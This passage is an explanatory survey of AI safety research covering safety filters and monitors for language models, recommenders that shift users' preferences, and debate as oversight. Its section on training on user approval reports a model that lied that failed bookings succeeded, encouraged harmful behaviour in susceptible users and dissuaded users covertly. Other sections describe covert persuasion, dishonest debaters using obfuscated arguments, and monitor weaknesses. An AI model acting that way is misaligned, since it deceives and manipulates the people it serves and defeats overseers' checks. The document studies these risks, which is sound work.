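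The safe set also depends on how large a disturbance the engineer assumes. If *d* can reach 0.2, the safe set shrinks to the range from −0.5 to 0.5. If it can reach 0.25, the range is only −0.25 to 0.25. Above that there is no safe set, because the system has to steer before it knows what the user will write. With a maximum of 0.26, for example, full steering can stop the drift from growing only while *x* is within 0.2 of zero, but a single disturbance can carry *x* from zero to 0.26. Underestimating the maximum disturbance is dangerous. An engineer who assumes a maximum of 0.05 will calculate that 1.2 is a safe state, which is wrong if the true maximum is 0.1.

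### A game that includes the person

In a conversation, much of the disturbance comes from the person, who is also reacting to what the AI system writes. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) therefore treats the exchange as a game. In one of its examples, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. A reply that suggests putting a bowl in the microwave contains no harmful text, but the child may pick a metal bowl. A good filter would change the reply to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

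The state in their model has three parts: the outside world, the person's beliefs and intentions, and the AI system's internal representation of the exchange. The system's outputs can change the person's beliefs and intentions, perhaps including what the person wants. Because the system can't fully observe the world or the person's mind, the analysis uses the system's internal representation, *z*.

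The AI system chooses its outputs to stay as far from failure as possible, and an imaginary opponent chooses the person's reactions to bring the exchange as close to failure as possible. The value of a starting state is

*V*(*z*) = max over AI strategies, min over the person's reactions, of the smallest ℓ(*z*ₜ) at any time *t*

Here ℓ is the safety margin, which is negative inside the failure set. The safe set contains every *z* for which *V*(*z*) is zero or more. In the drift example, the margin is 2 minus the size of *x*. When *x* is 1.1, the margin is still 0.9, but *V* is already negative.

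Bajcsy and Fisac model the user as an opponent to cover every plausible reaction without having to estimate how likely each one is, not because they assume users are hostile. The designer decides which reactions are plausible and may, for example, exclude knowingly harmful ones. This choice has the same effect as the limit on *d*. If the designer allows for almost any reaction, there may be no safe set, but if the designer allows for too few, the guarantee doesn't cover some real users.

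A filter for this game consists of a fallback strategy that aims only at safety, a monitor that checks whether the fallback would still work after a proposed output, and a rule for replacing outputs that fail the check. Bajcsy and Fisac prove that the exchange never enters the failure set if the monitor is accurate, the exchange starts in a state that the monitor approves, and the person's reactions stay within the allowed range. The model behind the filter can behave in any way, so nobody has to understand or trust it. This is an advantage over the off-switch theorem, which requires a machine that shares the person's goal. But the guarantee covers only failures that the AI system's internal representation registers as failures. If that representation doesn't register that the system has hurt someone, the exchange still counts as safe under the theorem.

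Language models lack several things that this method needs, including a suitable state. Bajcsy and Fisac note that engineers had previously built safety filters only for physical systems, whose states are quantities such as position and speed that follow well-understood laws. A language model's internal representation could serve as the state, but it may omit something the monitor needs. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) offers a test for this, which compares the best possible decision rule based on the monitor's input with the best rule based on the full state. If the second rule performs better, better training alone cannot close the gap without a change to the monitor's input, the available options or the task.

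The method also needs a model of the person that works across many contexts without being so pessimistic that the filter blocks everything. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest using language models to generate a range of possible human reactions, but they regard this as an open problem.

Finally, someone has to define failure, and there is no formula for financial ruin or psychological harm. Bajcsy and Fisac list four possible sources for a definition: rules set by designers, common sense a model has learned from its training data, direct feedback from users, and needs the system infers from a user's behaviour. Even with all of these, they expect only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, so very rare but severe failures would remain possible. They also warn that people could misuse a system that predicts users' reactions to manipulate those users.

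### Filters built for language models

Researchers have since built approximate versions. As an intermediate step, *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) used a learned state to stop robots from causing spills and other accidents that are hard to define in physical terms.

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, apply reachability to the text itself. The exact state would be everything the model has stored about the text so far. Because this grows with every token, they use a fixed-size summary instead, the model's internal representation of the latest token. They define failure using an existing classifier of offensive language, and train a small network to predict the worst score the text will reach if nobody intervenes. When the prediction crosses a threshold, the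 filter tries small random changes to the representation and applies the one with the best predicted outcome.

On five open models, the version that warned earliest did so 7 to 10 tokens in advance on average. Of the completions that would otherwise have been offensive, it made between 54% (Falcon-7B) and 85% (Qwen2-1.5B) inoffensive. These figures may overstate how well the method works, because the same classifier was used for both training and grading. Steering also made some text less coherent, such as a completion that asked how you would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

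False alarms are a larger problem. For Llama 2 7B, the monitor caught 98% of the unsafe completions but also flagged 25% of the safe ones. On one of the test sets, 14% of this model's completions were unsafe. At that rate, about six in ten alarms would be false. The method also leaves out the person, and its predictions cover only a single completion.

*BarrierSteer* (2026) similarly steers a model's internal states away from regions it has learned to treat as unsafe. Curved boundaries around these regions reduced the rate of harmful outputs to less than a third of the rate with straight ones, which suggests that straight boundaries separate safe and unsafe states poorly. A filter by Hu and colleagues (2026), which *TRACE* (2026) uses for comparison, is closer to Bajcsy and Fisac's proposal because its state represents the whole dialogue. It blocks turns that it predicts would push the conversation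 into the unsafe region. Its training data came from four automated attack methods, so it was trained on certain kinds of attacker but not on ordinary users whose conversations drift.

The fullest attempt is ReGuard, a system for AI agents. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), by Pandya, Bland and colleagues including Bajcsy and Fisac, describes how it works. ReGuard estimates whether safety is still achievable after a proposed action and supplies a replacement if it isn't. The researchers trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, in simulators, where it learned from outcomes such as a crash or an overspent budget instead of from labels on the text.

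In a driving simulation, ReGuard read a text description of the road and chose whether to steer left, steer right or go straight. It reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no training for the task, succeeded in 39.5% and failed in 59.4%. A comparable filter with exact data on the car and obstacles succeeded in 85.2% and failed in 13.2%, so reading the state from text reduced performance relatively little.

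Pandya and colleagues also used filters to guard other models' driving. A monitor trained to recognise only immediate crashes helped little, even with a good recovery strategy, because its alarms came too late for recovery. The filter that looks one step ahead in the drift example fails in the same way. ReGuard's own monitor also had a serious weakness. It recognised as unsafe only 56% of the actions from which its recovery strategy went on to fail, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to it.

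A shopping test was less informative. The agent had to bring a cart below $50 before checkout by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. ReGuard's base model, also without special training, succeeded with five.

In the test closest to the human–AI game, ReGuard advised a simulated driver played by another language model. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering action, so it only had to persuade the driver to take it. ReGuard's advice raised the driver's success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%. For a driver who listened only to advice that sounded urgent, the rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, and 57.1% of runs still failed. ReGuard intervened in 62% of steps with the first driver and 72% with the second, so it was far from intervening only at the boundary, although weak drivers presumably need more help.

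ReGuard needs a simulator that reports harm reliably, and nobody has one for most of what people discuss with chatbots. Its definition of failure is also fixed during training. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tries to remove the second restriction by letting users describe in plain language what a filter should prevent. The filter worked for some new instructions of familiar types, but it came with no guarantee and performed worse the more the instructions differed from those in its training. The simulated drivers also kept the same character throughout, whereas a real person may gradually come to rely on the advice or ignore it.

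## Does a system that learns from people change what they want? Models of shifting preferences

Bajcsy and Fisac's safety filter guards only against failures that someone has defined, but an AI system can change people in ways nobody thought to rule out. Developers train many systems to satisfy the preferences people reveal through clicks, ratings and purchases. If those preferences are part of the state, the system can score well either by giving people what they want or by changing what they want into something easier to supply.

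A system can change users' preferences without any plan to manipulate them. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, and changing a user's taste can raise it as effectively as choosing better content.

### A recommender that looks further ahead

Suppose a recommender shows a user content A or content B at each step. The user's taste for A is a number *x* between 0 and 1, starting at 0.2. Showing A moves *x* a tenth of the way towards 1, and showing B moves it a tenth of the way towards 0. The recommender earns 2*x* for showing A and 1 − *x* for showing B.

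At the start, A earns 0.4 and B earns 0.8, so a system that looks one step ahead shows B. The taste for A, *x*, then falls to 0.18, which makes B the better choice next time too. Showing A instead would earn less at first, but *x* would rise to 0.28 and then 0.352, and A earns more than B once *x* is above one third. In the long run, a system that keeps showing A earns almost 2 per step, compared with almost 1 for one that keeps showing B.

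| Steps that the system counts | Total from always showing A | Total from always showing B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 3.31 |
| 7 | 5.65 | 5.96 |
| 8 | 6.89 | 6.86 |
| 20 | 25.95 | 18.24 |

Always showing A is the best plan once the horizon, the number of steps the system counts, reaches 8. No mixture of A and B beats always showing the better of the two. The user and the payoffs are the same in every row, so the longer horizon alone creates the incentive to shift the user's taste. The one-step system also changes the user, but only as a side effect. Eight showings of B reduce the taste for A to 0.09.

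### Estimating and penalising the shift

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied this incentive with simulated users and tried to counteract it. They represented each user's preferences and each piece of content as directions on a circle, with preferences starting near 130°. Users find content more engaging the closer its direction is to theirs. They also gradually adopt preferences that suit the content they expect to see, an assumption taken from a model in economics. The researchers made users choose less randomly when their preferences are around 80° and 270°, so a recommender can earn more engagement by shifting preferences there.

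A company can't observe preferences directly, so the researchers trained a model to infer them from what users had been offered and what they chose. They had 10,000 records of ten steps each and used a quarter of them to check the model. Before deploying a new recommender, a company can run the model forward to predict how the recommender would change users' preferences.

To decide which changes to penalise, the researchers compared the user's preferences with their initial preferences and with those they would have developed under random recommendations. They call the changes under random recommendations natural preference shifts, and use them to approximate what would happen without a recommender. The penalised system maximises the sum of three scores, which rate its recommendations according to the user's current, initial and natural preferences.

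| System | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31% over the one-step system, but the recommendations had slightly negative value by the users' original standards. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by 30%, which a company might not accept.

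The penalised system was trained to maximise these scores, so it was bound to do well on them. A more useful finding is that the method still worked when the researchers trained the system on their learned model of users. Its three scores then totalled 15.52, compared with 16.05 for a system trained on the simulated users themselves. The learned model overestimated the unpenalised planner's total, predicting 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. A company relying on the model would have ranked the two systems correctly but underestimated the harm from the unpenalised one.

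Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a planning system would exploit the incentive, so their experiment doesn't measure how often real recommenders do so. Their method also needs a reasonably accurate model of how preferences lead to choices.

### Which self should judge?

The penalty assumes that a user's initial and natural preferences should count. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what could justify that assumption. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and one fixed reward function. They replace the fixed function with a family *R*_θ, where θ is the person's cognitive state: preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates an outcome.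 An action can change θ as well as the outside world.

The same event can now have different values under different θ, so an instruction to maximise reward is incomplete unless it specifies which θ to use. In the recommender example, eight showings of A raise the user's taste for A to 0.66, which makes A worth 1.31 to the user and B only 0.34. After eight showings of B instead, B is worth 0.91 and A only 0.17, so the user ends up approving of whichever plan was followed.

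Carroll and colleagues argue that the problem remains even if θ is part of the state and a single reward function depends on it, as in the recommender example. They say this approach either lets the current self judge each step, which is one debatable answer among several, or leaves the question open.

They compare eight answers. The table shows each one applied to the recommender example over eight steps, with a random feed representing the case of no system.

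| Who judges | What the recommender shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user at each step | Always A | Rewards changing the user whenever that pays |
| The user at the end | Always A | Ignores all earlier objections |
| The user at the start | Always B | Can lock in preferences the user would have outgrown |
| The user as they would have become without the system | B six times, then A twice | Gives up on helping users improve on that course |
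| The user at each step, but the system must leave the course of preferences unchanged | A random feed | May allow almost nothing useful |
| The user now, counting only the next step | Always B | Can still influence users, and is less capable |
| One chosen version of the user | A if that version's taste exceeds one third, otherwise B | Someone has to choose the version |
| Every version the user could become, none of whom may be worse off than without the system | A half the time on average, as in a random feed | May allow only inaction |

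Existing systems already use rough versions of some of these judges. A recommender that maximises long-run engagement lets the user judge at each step. Chatbot training based on human ratings is closer to letting the user judge at the end, because people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

In one of the paper's examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first exposure, which scores −100, but it turns him into a believer who values each further one at +100. If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at that time, converting him gives a positive total once it counts at least three steps. If it scores every step by his initial preferences, it leaves him alone. But if he was already a believer when the company measured his preferences, the system has to keep him a believer, even if he would later have changed his mind.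 *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly warns that a system tied closely to users' past preferences becomes more misaligned as the world changes.

Judging outcomes by the user's initial preferences doesn't prevent the system from changing the user. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike a poet's life. An assistant that serves his original ambition urges him to become a poet and to remain one, although he is unhappy at every later step.

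A short horizon isn't a general solution either. Carroll and colleagues prove that long horizons carry a risk in a simplified case with two reward functions and a one-way switch between them. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the switch than without it, and the user judges at each step, a sufficiently long horizon always makes the switch optimal, because any initial loss is finite while the gain continues. But clickbait attracts attention now and loses trust later, so a one-step system uses it and a system with a longer horizon may avoid it.

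All eight answers have trouble because the equations don't specify which influence is legitimate. The recommender that plans ahead looks manipulative if A is a gambling stream, but the same numbers describe good teaching if A is a series of mathematics lessons that a pupil comes to enjoy. A rule that permits the lessons based only on these numbers must also permit the gambling.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that the strictest of the eight criteria, which protects every version of the user, would often recommend doing nothing. They consider influence unavoidable, so they propose constraints on how it may happen. For example, a system shouldn't set people's immediate wants against their longer-term values, and people should endorse the course of events in hindsight. This second test again lets the user judge at the end, so on its own it would approve of a persuader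 thorough enough to change that judgment. The proposal therefore depends on its separate limits on manipulation, and someone would still have to decide where to set them.

### Language models trained on users' approval

These examples show what an ideal planner would do, but actual training might never find such strategies. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Llama 3 8B, a small, safety-trained language model. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model towards replies with high ratings and away from those with low ones, then repeated this with the updated model.

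Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-style conversations, the model encouraged users who wanted support for drug abuse or violence. When a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure, the model claimed the booking had succeeded. It left out the drawbacks of harmful acts, such as trying a first cigarette, when users who went ahead tended to give better ratings afterwards. It also agreed with even the most extreme political opinions.

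In those runs, every user rewarded the bad behaviour. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of users do so. The background information typically hinted that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while treating the other 98% appropriately. It still did this when the background information didn't mention gullibility. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

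Adding ordinary safety data to the training made little difference, even when it was three quarters of the total. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, the trained model stopped lying about bookings but instead tried to talk users out of their trips, which is harder to detect.

So training on approval can teach a model to influence people without anyone intending it. The experiment is weaker evidence that models learn to change people's preferences, because conversations lasted only one or two turns and the model mostly exploited tendencies that the simulated users already had. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. The recommender example's main prediction therefore remains untested in language models. The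 study also had no real users, although the researchers argue that a small minority of people plausibly give feedback of this kind.

### How fast do real opinions move?

The incentive to change people matters only if the system can change them within its horizon. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measured this in 3,160 people, who first used a purpose-built chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the topic fitted naturally. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

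Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these shifts would correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The smaller shift could be zero, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

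Part of the explanation is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added an economics news story and suggested topics to create more openings. But Velez and colleagues estimate that even people who received the argument moved by only 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert passages were also short, with a median of 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. This fits with *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which attributes AI's advantage over skilled human persuaders to how much information it can supply quickly.

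In the recommender example, every exposure adds to the shift, but the effect of the covert arguments didn't clearly accumulate. Weekly surveys found no growing effect, and people whose usual conversations offered more openings received over twice as many arguments, but their opinions moved no further. Opinions can also drift back. In a side experiment, a chatbot that presented social media favourably moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later.

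We can use these results to roughly check the assumption that taste moves a tenth of the way at each step. Participants began in the middle or on one side of a five-point scale, so the end the chatbot argued for was 2 to 4 points away on average. The open conversation moved them 0.49 points, or 12–25% of that distance. A tenth per step is therefore plausible if each step is a full, open argument and later arguments work as well as the first.

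Eight weeks of covert argument moved people only 0.05 points, or about 0.2–0.3% of the distance per week. At that speed, with one step a week and everything else in the example unchanged, showing A would overtake showing B only after four to nine years. If opinions drift back between exposures, that might never happen. A company that plans a few months ahead would gain little from this kind of persuasion. It might also lose users, because people in the covert group were somewhat more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

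The estimate applies to occasional remarks under deliberately restrained instructions, on a topic chosen because opinions about it should be easy to change. Covert influence can be much stronger when people ask for advice on the decision being influenced. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people consulted an AI adviser about choices such as which fitness tracker to buy. Hidden instructions to promote a worse option shifted preferences towards such options by up to 38 percentage points, and most participants still called the adviser helpful. But the experiment measured preferences immediately after the advice, so it doesn't show that the change lasted.

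Recommenders also have more opportunities to influence a user than a chatbot does, because they select most of what the user sees. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 users of the social network X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on moved opinions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off for people who already used it had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. In the recommender example, taste moves back as easily as it moves forward, so a more realistic model would need a different speed in each direction and a state that includes the accounts a person follows.

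Calibrating any of these speeds requires a comparison group, because people's answers also change without persuasion. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeatedly asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. When participants saw the same question again within two weeks, they changed their answer 6–20% of the time on average. Some had apparently changed how they made the decision, while others seemed to be answering inconsistently. A system that treated every changed answer as a new preference would overestimate how fast preferences change.

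Averages can also hide large differences between people. A mean shift of 0.034 standard deviations could come from everyone moving slightly, or from 2% of people moving by 1.7 standard deviations and the rest not moving. Velez and colleagues' chatbot wasn't trained to look for susceptible people, but the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned to find them because this raised its ratings. A preference model that assumes everyone's preferences shift at the same speed would miss harm concentrated among susceptible people.

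## Can a weaker judge rely on stronger AI systems that argue against each other? Debate as a game

People's approval is a poor training signal when they can't check what an AI system tells them. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, simulated users rewarded a chatbot for claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose training a second system to point out such falsehoods.

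### The rules of the game

Two AI systems, usually called Alice and Bob, receive a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system, picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Both sides may give the same answer, so the rules don't force anyone to lie.

In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply that could change the judge's mind. A debater who switches to another line of argument loses, so the judge never hears about the beaches or the weather.

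The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best strategy, and at equilibrium both sides tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold for some questions and judges but not others.

### One path through a tree

A debate can settle a question that is too big for the judge to answer alone, as a small version of one of their examples shows. Suppose the judge wants to know how many of the numbers from 0 to 15 are prime but has time to test only one of them. The correct answer is 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says 7. The rules require her to say how many of her 7 primes are in each half of the range. Bob then picks the half whose count he disputes, and they repeat this until a single number is left.

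| Range in dispute | Primes Alice claims | Actual primes | How Alice divides her claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 | |

The judge only has to check that Alice's numbers add up and that 15 isn't prime. Two true counts can't add up to a false total, so whenever Alice splits a false total, her count for at least one half must be false. Bob can keep choosing a half with a false count until one number is left. If she starts with the true total, she can give true counts throughout, and Bob has no false count to challenge.

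The tree of possible debates has sixteen end points, and the judge sees one. One is enough only because Bob chose the path. A judge who picked halves at random would have a one in sixteen chance of reaching the false claim about the number 15. Doubling the range adds one round, so a debate about a billion numbers takes about 30 rounds.

Irving and colleagues describe the power of such debates using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. A judge working alone can solve problems in the class P, which take polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one AI system supplies an argument and the judge checks it, together they can solve problems in the class NP, where every "yes" answer has a proof that the judge can check in polynomial time. For example, finding a delivery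 route shorter than 100 km may be hard, but checking a proposed route is easy.

If Bob can object, Alice needs an argument *x* that survives every objection *y*, so the question becomes "is there an *x* such that, for every *y*, the judge accepts?" Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every", which lets debate solve harder problems. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting primes is in this class, because a computer can go through the numbers one at a time and store only a running total.

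The theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal debate gives the right answer. It assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes mistakes. Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy for debates judged by people.

### The digit experiment

They also ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each picture. With six pixels chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits. In the debates, an honest player named the correct digit, a dishonest one named another, and they took turns revealing a total of six pixels. The judge sided with the honest player 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

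Much of this gain depended on making the liar name a digit at the start. When the liar didn't have to name one and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit, the judge's accuracy was only 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Successful lies also exploited particular weaknesses of the judge, which was easy to convince that a 4 was a 9.

The players couldn't misreport a pixel, whereas a language model can make a false claim in any sentence. The players also chose their pixels by searching through possible continuations of the game with full access to the judge. The experiment therefore shows what near-optimal play can achieve, which may differ from what training produces.

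### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Bob won the debate about primes because he could tell which half contained the error. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debates between people and found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument whose fatal error was very hard to locate. They call these obfuscated arguments and could construct one for every physics question they were studying.

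*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a number that is the product of two very large primes. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and asserts that no range contains an actual factor. A fast test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, so Bob knows that at least one assertion is false. To find out which, he would have to factor the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. He will almost certainly challenge a range that contains no factor, and the judge will side with Alice.

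The judge can't reject every long argument that might contain a hidden error, because an honest debater may need a long argument too, and a dishonest opponent can then insist that it must be wrong somewhere. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater defends and the other disputes. Checking a random step rarely settles the dispute, since even a flawed argument may have only one wrong step in 1,000. Barnes and Christiano doubt that the factoring example would cause trouble in practice, since judges could learn to distrust arguments of that kind. But they found nothing that distinguished the dishonest physics arguments from honest ones.

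### First reply: write out the whole argument

The PSPACE theorem doesn't run into this problem because a Bob with unlimited computing power can always find the error. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) look for rules under which an honest debater with limited computing power can still win. In one of their protocols, Alice writes out her entire argument, Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen et al. prove that the honest side needs little more computing time than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

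People don't always agree, so another of their theorems treats each human judgement as partly random. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and estimates that 75% of people would call it clearly flawed. If Bob disputes her estimate, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who call the study clearly flawed is close enough to 75%.

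This works only if the final answer isn't too sensitive to such estimates. If every probability changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must change by no more than *K*δ. The number of human judgements grows with *K*² but not with the length of the argument. Even with *K* = 1, the published protocol's constants require about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, although the computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

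Obfuscation fails under these rules because Bob can go through the steps one by one, but this requires Alice to write them all out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument people can check may be far too long to produce, even when the AI system's own computation is short. The debaters then have to start with broad claims and break down only some of them, which makes obfuscation possible again.

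### Second reply: let Bob say how unsure he is

The prover–estimator protocol of 2025 lets debaters break claims down, but no longer requires Bob to find the error. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice picks a subclaim to examine further and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. They repeat this until a person judges the last claim. Alice gains points when she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses points when she is wrong, in proportion to the size of the error.

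Suppose an obfuscated argument has four subclaims, one of which is false, and neither Alice nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each a 75% chance of being true. Alice picks one and bets that his estimate is too low, and a person then judges whether the subclaim is true. She gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the other time, so on average she gains nothing from the obfuscation, even though Bob hasn't found the error.

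Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice might use, some Bob who needs comparable computing power can keep her from profiting from wrong answers. Her average payoff against him is at most the fraction of her answers that are correct times 1/ρ^(*d*+1), plus a small error, where *d* is the number of levels in the argument and ρ measures the argument's sensitivity. They also prove that an honest Alice can earn at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average against any Bob, if she knows the answers to her own subclaims and her argument is stable.

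An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of changing. For example, suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the argument concludes that most studies do. A critic has to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to change the conclusion. If the critic picks that quarter at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being overturned and the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 4. In an argument with 100 steps that must all be correct, an error in one random step gives each step only a 1% chance of being wrong but always changes the conclusion, so ρ is 100.

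Without stability, Bob could make a true conclusion look doubtful by slightly lowering the probability of every subclaim, and each of his errors would be too small to earn Alice much reward. The protocol may therefore reject correct arguments that lack stability. That is safer than accepting false ones, but it excludes much careful reasoning, including many mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in a language that a computer can check, and use debate only for less exact ones.

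The bound on Bob's "comparable" computing needs grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim per level, so Alice can use only a few subclaims at a time. The first preprint defined stability in a way that made the main proof fail. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are now co-authors, found and corrected the mistake.

Such guarantees may not require debate. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols in which a single prover, with no opponent, convinces a judge who has much less computing power.

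### Do debates help real judges?

All these theorems assume that the judge answers simple questions correctly, or at least makes only random errors. Experiments with real judges usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer that may be wrong.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 507 people judged statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology. Judges in the debate condition chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with consultancy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate judges started below 50% partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the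 topic, and even after the debate they did only moderately better than guessing. A weighted vote among several judges was more accurate, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that human judges were 70.1% accurate on controversial factual claims, and that language models playing particular kinds of people were up to 78.5% accurate. But Carro and colleagues found no consistent benefit for language-model judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

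*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation for such mixed results. In the experiment, one system answered a programming or logic problem and a critic agreed or disagreed. The judge, a weaker model, could see the problem and the answer. The researchers scored judges on how well they recognised right and wrong answers. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, debate improved the score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairings, it made no difference.

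Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and a single critique provided nearly all the benefit. This fits the theory poorly, because in the PSPACE theorem debate gets its power from many rounds of reply.

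### How far behind can a judge be?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate how oversight depends on the skill gap between the overseer and the system it oversees. They use Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. The overseer succeeds with probability

*p* = 1/(1 + 10^((*E*ₕ − *E*ᵍ)/400))

where *E*ᵍ is the overseer's rating at the task and *E*ₕ is its opponent's. Equal ratings give 50%, and an overseer 400 points behind succeeds about 9% of the time.

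A model's rating at one task can differ from its general ability. Engels and colleagues measure general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They relate task rating to general ability with a curve made of three straight pieces. The curve is flat where models are too weak to do the task at all, rises as they improve, and flattens again once more ability brings no advantage. For example, perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, whatever their general ability. The researchers leave out a flat piece if the data don't show it.

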